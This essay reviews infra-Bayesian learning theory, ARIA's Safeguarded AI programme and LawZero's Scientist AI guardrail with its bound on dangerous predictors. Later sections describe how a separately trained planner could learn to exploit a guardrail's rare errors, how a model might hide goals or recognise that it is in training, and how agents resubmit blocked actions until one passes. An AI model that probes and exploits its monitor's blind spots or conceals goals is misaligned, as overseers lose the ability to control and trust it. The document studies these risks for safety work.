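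Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains the idea with a two-urn experiment. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has 100 balls in unknown proportions. People usually pay less for a bet that pays $100 if it's on the unknown urn than if it's on the known one, whether they bet on red or on black. No single probability of red can explain this, because the values of the two bets on the unknown urn would have to add up to $100. A range of probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6 can explain it, since each bet is then worth $40 in the worst case, compared with $50 for the known urn. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) describes the ends of such a range as prices. Someone with this range would buy the bet for up to $40 and sell it for no less than $60.

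An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value over the set. Diffractor and Vanessa call the imaginary opponent who picks the worst member "Murphy".

This rule helps when a real opponent selects the cases, as a planner does when it chooses which actions to submit. In Gelb's example, two yes-or-no questions are each equally likely to have either answer. Omega, who can predict both the answers and the bets, asks one of them. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who treats Omega's choice as unrelated to the answers, expects to gain 5 cents. But three quarters of the time he would get at least one question wrong, and Omega then asks him that one, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid's hypothesis allows every way Omega might choose, so she refuses to bet.

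Partial hypotheses also solve the problem in the pipe example. Suppose the brittle model uses a range of 0.01 to 0.04 for the daily alarm probability and 0.60 to 0.90 for the probability of harm at 9 bar. Each range contains the true value, so a ten-year record of alarms no longer counts against the model. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* applies the same idea to tiger conservation, where the yearly risk of local extinction without intervention might be anywhere from 0.08 to 0.20. Any limit on losses that holds for every process in the range also holds for the true one.

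However, the smooth model can have ranges too, such as 0.01 to 0.04 for alarms and 0 to 0.02 for harm at 9 bar. The alarms cannot rule out this model either, so the designer must decide how to combine the two models. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes two options. A *classical mixture* gives each hypothesis a weight and uses the weighted average of their worst cases. With weights of 0.95 for the smooth model and 0.05 for the brittle one, the estimate of harm is 0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.064. A *Knightian mixture* has no weights and takes the worst case across both models, so the estimate is 0.90.

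Under the classical mixture, the decision about 9 bar again depends on the prior. The Knightian mixture blocks 9 bar whatever happens at lower pressures. Infra-Bayesianism keeps irrelevant errors from eliminating a useful warning, but it does not supply the missing information about the pipes.

### Updating on an observation

An agent that plans for the worst case can contradict its own plan once it learns something. Diffractor and Vanessa show this with an agent that sees a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". The agent is in one of two possible worlds and has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it earns 1 for naming the side shown and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 whatever it says if the coin shows tails. If the coin shows heads, it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

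When the coin shows tails, answering "tails" is better in COPY and makes no difference in REVERSE HEADS. The table shows the expected value of each plan for heads, assuming the agent answers "tails" on tails.

| Answer if the coin shows heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Heads" | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| "Tails" | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

If the agent cannot randomise, its best plan is to say "tails" in both cases. If the coin then shows heads, an agent that considers only the current situation finds that each answer earns 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

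The infra-Bayesian update avoids this by storing an extra number, the *offset*, with each distribution:

1. Keep the probabilities of all histories that agree with the observation, without rescaling them, and remove the other histories.
2. Add to the offset the expected value that the agent would have earned in the removed histories.
3. Shift and rescale the whole set together, so that a certain reward of 0 is worth 0 and a certain reward of 1 is worth 1.

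After heads, the offset is 0.50 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Adding half the reward for the current answer gives the numbers in the table, so the agent still says "tails". The third step changes the worst cases from 0.25 and 0.50 to 0 and 0.50, which keeps their order.

If every hypothesis contains just one distribution and the agent combines hypotheses by weight, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In general, the rule also depends on what the agent would have done in situations that did not arise. Imprecise probability by itself has no offset.

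### Proved guarantees

The learning theorems compare the agent's reward with what the best policy could guarantee if the agent knew the true hypothesis but not Murphy's choices. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), Murphy may respond to everything the agent has done so far. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and a low-regret agent eventually earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable of them guarantees.

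Appel and Kosoy prove a regret bound for tasks that restart after H steps. With S states, A actions and T episodes, the bound grows as H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. For 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a million episodes, this is a regret of about 0.7 per episode, also ignoring constants. An earlier bound by Tian and co-authors gives 3.7.

Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient one for a special kind of bandit, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. Its regret grows roughly as √T. They also prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, so these probably have no efficient algorithm.

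None of these results bounds the probability of harm from an action, and the learners have to experiment. Kosoy and Pathak describe a simpler learner that starts with a small region of outcomes treated as possible and enlarges the region when observations fall outside it. If an arm has no possible outcome in that region, the learner tries the arm to find out more. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best worst case. Because the region is deliberately small, those worst cases tend to be too favourable.

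Such a learner is pessimistic about what Murphy will do under a given hypothesis, but optimistic about which hypothesis is true. At the waterworks, it might set the pressure to 9 bar early on. Trying a bad setting does little harm in a bandit, where each round starts afresh, but a burst main may be a trap. According to *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, infra-Bayesianism does not try to solve the problem of traps, and its general guarantees so far are "pretty weak". Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning does address traps, by relying on a mentor.

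### A first test and the price of caution

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner and tested it on a bandit with a trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3. In risky worlds, the 0.7 arm also occasionally causes a loss of 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent used a Knightian mixture of safe and risky worlds, while the Bayesian agents started with a fixed probability that the world was risky. The table gives the results for agents that always chose the action with the highest estimated value.

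| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.99 | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior 0.01 | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. But when nearly all worlds were safe, its median regret was about 100 times the Bayesian agent's. In a safe world, an agent that chooses the worse arm 99 times has a regret of 39.6.

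The experiment does not test the case for which Kosoy and Appel designed the theory, where no hypothesis is exactly true. The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior still gave risky worlds a weight of 0.01, so its hypotheses included the true one. A pessimistic agent using a credible set with a cut-off below 0.01 would also have taken the risk seriously at the start. The software handles only small sets of hypotheses, and only decisions without lasting states, so it could not yet plan for a real waterworks.

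Choosing the sets is also difficult. A set that is too narrow excludes the truth, so the guarantee no longer applies, while one that is too wide may keep the agent from ever benefiting from experience. In another of Aryal and colleagues' tests, the hypothesis was that one arm gave a reward with any probability from 0.3 to 0.7 and the other with any probability from 0.4 to 0.8, with new values at every step. The agent always chose the second arm, even if the first kept giving rewards more often. This is sensible against an opponent who might make the first arm look good and then lower its probability of reward, but wasteful if the first arm is simply better. To do well in a complicated world, an agent may need sets so detailed that specifying them is nearly as hard as specifying a complete model.

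### Sets of distributions in the Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) originally planned to build its gatekeeper from scientific world models and mathematical proofs. The programme's first leader, David Dalrymple, was also lead author on the guaranteed safe AI framework, whose formal world models return sets of distributions.

Experts can use such a set of distributions for a different purpose from an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, to record what they do not know. A verifier can then check a policy against every distribution in the set. The agent does not need to run experiments, but the result depends on the ranges the experts give. If they say the probability of harm at 9 bar is anywhere between 0.01 and 0.80, the verifier cannot certify the action at a threshold of 0.06.

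ARIA originally meant to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation that would develop the machine-learning part, but later moved the money into modelling and verification tools. Ammann describes a first phase that funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. After abandoning the non-profit plan in late 2025, ARIA also decided to shift the main focus of the applications work to cybersecurity, Ammann reports. The earlier call for applications had suggested energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

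Cybersecurity is probably an easier place to start, because a program's code is nearly a complete description of what the program will do. A proof about the code can cover inputs that nobody has tried.

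## LawZero's Scientist AI as a guardrail

Most actions by AI agents can't be described this near-completely, because their effects depend on people, companies and ageing infrastructure. LawZero, a non-profit, wants to build a guardrail for these cases. Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. LawZero's planned system, *Scientist AI*, would use a neural network to estimate the posterior probability of statements in ordinary language, including statements about harm.

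The 2025 proposal *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* lists three uses for a Scientist AI: speeding up science, checking the actions of AI agents, and helping people build smarter AI more safely. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) call a system agentic to the extent that it combines intelligence, goals and *affordances*, meaning ways to act on the world. LawZero wants a system with as much intelligence as possible but little in the way of goals or affordances.

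Bengio and colleagues then published the mathematics in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (July 2026). They argue that the network's answers would be accurate and, separately, that training would be very unlikely to produce a dangerous network.

### What people say and what is true

A language model trained to predict text learns what people would say, including their mistakes and their goals. For Scientist AI, developers would first sort the training text into two kinds of record, a step called *contextualization*. Measurements, proofs and program outputs would become factual statements. Almost everything else would become a *communication act*, such as "the manufacturer stated in its 2019 brochure that the mains tolerate 10 bar". Web pages claiming that the Earth is flat would then be evidence about the people who wrote them.

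Whether the mains tolerate 10 bar becomes a *latent variable*, a statement whose truth nobody has observed. Whenever a record reports a claim, the network must assign a probability to the claim itself as part of explaining why someone made it. If manufacturers tend to exaggerate, the network can explain why the brochure makes the claim without assigning the claim a high probability. Users then ask about the mains in the factual form, which is whether they tolerate 10 bar.

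On many topics, such as people's motives, the network has hardly any verified facts from which to learn what the factual form means. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes a podcast on AI, Bengio said that theorems and program outputs mainly teach the network the form, which it must carry over to other subjects. If it did this badly, he expected it to give probabilities far from 0 and 1. Bengio and colleagues add that one fact can explain many claims by different people, so a network that has to compress its data should come to rely on facts. But "true" might also come to mean something like "what a well-informed person would say", which would be hard to notice wherever informed people are wrong. The paper assumes that the network learns the intended meaning and suggests testing this with paraphrases and paired questions. It also states what contextualization must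 achieve but gives no algorithm for it.

### Approximating the posterior

The central network, the *Predictor* Q, takes a context x and a statement y and returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the posterior probability P_n(y | x) after n records. The prior favours causal models with short descriptions. Developers would train Q on a loss J that is zero only if every answer equals the posterior.

Nobody can calculate this posterior directly, so LawZero relies on *amortised inference*, which means training a network on many cases so that it can produce answers to new questions quickly, without searching through all the hypotheses each time. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 method by Deleu and co-authors as an early implementation. It trains a network to build causal graphs piece by piece, generating each finished graph with probability proportional to its prior times its likelihood. This avoids computing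 the sum over all graphs in Bayes' rule.

Five variables allow 29,281 causal graphs without loops, few enough to compare such a network with the exact posterior, but ten variables allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. There is therefore evidence that amortised inference works on small, well-defined problems, but a posterior over everything people can say in English would cover a far larger space.

A second network, the *Explainer*, proposes latent statements relevant to a question. For a question about harm at 9 bar, it might propose "the old mains burst above 8 bar". If the Predictor gives this statement a probability of 0.10 and otherwise agrees with the severe and mild pipe models, the average is again 0.089 and the guardrail blocks the action.

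In practice, the system would estimate the average by sampling. If it draws 20 truth values for the statement, there is a 12% chance that all 20 are false. The estimate is then the mild model's 0.01, and the guardrail allows the action. If the Explainer never proposes anything about old mains, the result depends on the Predictor's direct answer.

The design does not search for the most pessimistic credible hypothesis. Fornasiere and colleagues write that if two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system averages over both and has no drive to find out which is right. For the mild and severe pipe models, the decision about 9 bar would again depend on the prior.

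### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor that can influence events can be accurate without understanding them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose and then plays badly on purpose. *Consequence-invariance* is the requirement that training never reward a prediction for what happens after someone releases it.

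Each training run uses a fixed dataset. Developers must not use reinforcement learning on the effects of answers, or choose between saved versions of the network by how well they performed in use. They may add later observations, as ordinary records, to the dataset for a new run. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the consequences of its own answers, because the loss depends on whether its forecasts were accurate, not on whether the outcome was welcome.

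A company could easily break this rule by accident. If it retired an unpopular Predictor and kept a popular one, it would be selecting for the consequences of their predictions, even if each training run followed the rule.

Publishing a forecast can change the outcome it predicts. If voters follow a trusted system, for example, whichever of two candidates it names as the winner might win. Training therefore includes questions of the form "if the system published 60%, what would the probability be?" Ordinary code around the Predictor, called the *scaffold*, then chooses what to publish using written criteria that people can audit. Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such hypothetical questions accurately is an open problem.

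Bengio and colleagues also define consequence invariance formally, using exchanges of possible futures that keep the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A consequence-invariant Predictor must give the same answers after any such exchange, and a consequence-invariant training process must treat the two versions of a Predictor alike.

In the paper's example, a number moves one step left or right at a time, and published predictions influence the direction. Because left and right are mirror images, a consequence-invariant Predictor cannot push the number towards +5 from both sides, but it can push it towards 0, which is its own mirror image. A burst main and an intact one normally have different prior probabilities, so a symmetry like this one cannot simply swap them. The formal property is thus narrower than its name suggests and, according to the paper, hard to certify from a network's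 answers.

### The guardrail and the whole deployment

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a specified harm H with and without the release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success and a 30% chance that releasing this number leads to harm, so the scaffold returns no prediction.

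The rule is the same log-odds comparison as before, with a limit of α on the increase from each answer. A second limit, A_safe, applies to the whole deployment. Answers that each meet the first limit can together exceed the second. Suppose the probability of harm is one in a million if the system never answers, and each answer adds 0.01 to the log-odds. With α = 0.02, every answer passes. If the effects add up, 1,000 answers raise the log-odds by 10 and the probability of harm to about 2%.

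Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor *dangerous* if running it behind its own guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe relative to a system that never answers. Both probabilities of H come from the posterior P_n.

### The bound

Training starts from a random network and includes further randomness, so each run has some probability of producing a dangerous Predictor. To assess that probability, Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into *loss bands*, within which the value of J is nearly the same.

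- R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, when networks come from random initialization without training.
- C_bad is a limit on how many times larger training can make that fraction, in any band and at any step.

The theorem is that, at every training step,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

The proof averages the bands' dangerous fractions after training, weighting each band by the probability that training ends there. Suppose there are two bands, with dangerous fractions of one and four in a million before training, so R_shell is 4 × 10⁻⁶. If C_bad is 100, the fractions after training are at most 0.0001 and 0.0004. The overall probability is therefore at most 0.0004, whichever band training tends to end up in.

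With a C_bad of 250,000 or more, the same bound would be 1 or higher and would be uninformative. The theorem's usefulness therefore depends entirely on the arguments that both factors are small.

### Why the factors might be small

The argument for a small R_shell applies only to harms that require either many coordinated errors or very large errors. Bengio and colleagues describe a mental-health chatbot, monitored by a guardrail, that slowly harms 100 users, with 100 critical moments for each. This harm occurs only if the guardrail misjudges all 10,000 moments. If one Predictor in a hundred made each error, independently of the others, the fraction making all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

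The paper presents this number only as an illustration, and it is doubtful that the errors are independent. A neural network uses the same weights for every question, so one flaw can cause thousands of errors. If one Predictor in a million has not learned that slow manipulation is harmful, that flaw alone may make it misjudge all 10,000 moments, and the fraction is then about 10⁻⁶ or more.

An appendix replaces the independence assumption with a geometric argument. It treats a Predictor's error as a direction in a space with d dimensions, of which m matter for the harm. For a random direction, the share of the squared error that falls in the harmful dimensions averages m/d. With d = 10,000 and m = 100, this is 1%. If danger requires a share of at least 10%, the appendix's formula gives a probability of danger below 10⁻³¹³. But the errors of trained networks need not point in random directions.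 Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate can fail if harmful errors lie along directions that hardly change the loss.

They argue that C_bad should be small because consequence-invariant training provides no signal that favours danger. Any enrichment must come from an accidental link between danger and something that training responds to, such as the gradients of the loss. They propose checking for such links among Predictors with similar losses. The argument seems reasonable for elaborate deception, since there is no obvious reason why ordinary accuracy training would favour it. It seems weaker for simple blind spots, which scarce or one-sided data could produce repeatedly across training runs.

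Neither factor can be calculated in practice. R_shell is especially hard because it covers untrained networks that happen to have a low loss, and almost no untrained networks do. Researchers could refute a claimed value by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not confirm the value.

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| The exact posterior is consequence-invariant | proved |
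| The danger probability is at most C_bad × R_shell | proved, if C_bad exists |
| C_bad and R_shell are small | argued informally |
| The Predictor approaches the posterior on the questions it receives | assumed |
| With exact posterior answers, the guardrail keeps total risk within A_safe | assumed |
| Some causal model under consideration is correct | assumed, for accuracy |
| The factual form keeps its intended meaning | assumed |

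Even without the claim about C_bad, a simpler result holds. The system becomes safe in the limit if the Predictor converges to the posterior and the posterior's own guardrail is good enough. This result gives no guarantee for networks partway through training.

### Safe according to the posterior

Because danger is measured under the posterior, the theorem can hold even if the town floods. Suppose the severe pipe model has a posterior weight of 0.01, and the probability of harm is 0.01 if the pumps stay at 5 bar. Raising the pressure to 9 bar brings the posterior average to 0.0179, which increases the log-odds of harm by only 0.59, so a guardrail with α = 1 allows the action. If the severe model is true, the log-odds actually increase by 5.98.

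A perfect Predictor makes this mistake too. The paper excludes unintentional mistakes caused by limited data or computing power. It also excludes most harms that a single wrong answer can cause, and one wrong approval can burst a main.

Unlike the new theorem, the 2024 harm bound limits the true probability of harm, but it requires the true world model to be among the candidates and the posterior to be exact. The new theorem requires neither because it addresses the danger of a network working against its users.

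### When a planner chooses the questions

The accuracy argument is meant to show that the Predictor has *epistemic caution*, meaning it is rarely much more confident than the posterior. With a tolerance of 0.1, the Predictor fails on a question if it gives a probability below 0.05 while the posterior is above 0.10, or above 0.95 while the posterior is below 0.90. Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of such failures tends to zero with more training. The proof is short because it assumes that large gaps between the Predictor and the posterior become vanishingly rare among the questions asked in use. They acknowledge that after any finite amount of training, some rare questions may still get overconfident answers.

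Suppose this error occurs on one in a million questions from ordinary users. If a planner makes no question more than 1,000 times as common as it is among those users, at most 0.1% of the planner's questions will trigger the error. Without such a limit, the planner can find one question that triggers the error and ask it every time.

Formally, the assumption covers every question the system receives, including the planner's. It therefore requires the Predictor to be accurate exactly where the planner looks for mistakes. Developers could add the planner's past proposals to the next dataset, but by then the planner may be searching elsewhere.

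Bengio accepted much of this in the 80,000 Hours interview. He said that a policy trained separately by reinforcement learning could learn to find the guardrail's errors, particularly if it had data on past rejections, and he called the completely adversarial case "hopeless". He replied that the system can also estimate how reliable each answer is and reject questions where it is unsure. He added that developers can train the planner and guardrail together, as one network, so that the planner is not over-optimised where the guardrail is uncertain.

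The first reply helps only if the estimate of reliability is reliable on unusual questions, and neural networks often give unreliable estimates far from their training data. The second is more promising, but it does not apply to LawZero's first product. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) recommends using Scientist AI to monitor frontier systems, which other companies train.

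The theorem does not carry over to that use. Bengio summed up the guarantee as protection against anything a randomly initialised network could not do. Such a network cannot carry out a long deception, but it can easily fail to stop someone else's planner. If its harm estimate is 0.5 with or without the proposed action, the increase in log-odds is zero, and a guardrail with any positive α lets the action through. A useless Predictor guarding a harmful planner would therefore count as dangerous. Since nearly all Predictors are useless before training, R_shell would be close to 1.

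An absolute threshold would fix this failure by blocking an answer of 0.5. But it would also bring back the problem of emergencies, where refusing to act is risky too. Bengio and colleagues say that agents built around the Predictor need their own safety case.

*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) suggests another change to the guardrail, in which the oracle would report a range of probabilities and the scaffold would use the upper end to decide whether to deploy, abstain or defer. This is close to the worst-case rule of the 2024 bound and would be over-cautious in the same way.

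### Knowledge that the network does not report

A network might represent internally that a main has burst and still answer according to what the log will show, because it was trained on logs. Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*. It is hard because people cannot supply correct labels for things they do not know.

Bengio and colleagues reply that Scientist AI names its latent variables in ordinary language, so users can ask about them directly. The final probability also depends on the Explainer's statements, so a plausible story that does not support its conclusion should produce inconsistent probabilities, which the loss penalises.

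They concede that this is only a partial solution, because the network could still contain beliefs that never appear as statements. They think a hidden goal would have to show up in the explanations or cause a long series of coordinated errors, and the theorem covers the second possibility. Their reply is therefore only as strong as the argument that C_bad and R_shell are small.

### Agents built on the Predictor

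Anyone with a good predictor can use it to find the action most likely to achieve a goal, and then take that action. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* argues that a promise not to build such an agent is a matter of governance, and that no theorem about training can secure it. Bengio and colleagues do not rule out agents, but they want any goals to be written in code that people can inspect. LawZero is working on an agentic version of Scientist AI. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that someone could remove the guardrail, and that international agreements are also needed. *AI Safety* (2026) treats the Predictor as one layer of protection, alongside independent verification and operational controls.

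The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* raises a related worry about the 2025 proposal. If asked how to cure cancer, the system might give a plan whose steps include building an AI agent. The later guardrail should catch this if the Predictor predicts the harm.

The same post argues that a system cannot learn cause and effect from observation alone. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easy to obtain, for example that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. Bengio answers that the training data can include other people's actions and their results. He also suggests that a guarded agent could choose experiments by how much they would reduce uncertainty. Before a test at 9 bar, though, that agent's guardrail would have to assess whether the test was safe.

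### Experiments so far

No test of a trained Scientist AI guardrail seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In November, LawZero's research page featured one experimental paper, on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence and asked the model which sentence it was. The models often answered perfectly. Some could also learn to tell random noise from *dropout*, a disturbance that developers use in training. A model might use this ability to recognise that it is in training. That matters for hidden goals, but the experiments did not test the guardrail.

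Bengio described two planned experiments to 80,000 Hours. One would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size and data. The other would fine-tune a larger existing model, which is much cheaper but loses the mathematical guarantee, because the guarantee requires a random start. Training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions of dollars. The team had already found that the benchmark scores of most open models fell after a little fine-tuning on anything, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training reduces ability.

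The nearest evidence comes from a different system. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026), whose title is its main finding, compared language-model agents without risk predictions, with predictions they could ignore, and with a guardrail that blocked actions. In the third condition, an agent could revise and resubmit a blocked action, and the guardrail checked every revision. An agent can therefore make several attempts even if it isn't trying to evade the guardrail, and a revised action may pass either because it is safer or because the guardrail misjudges it.
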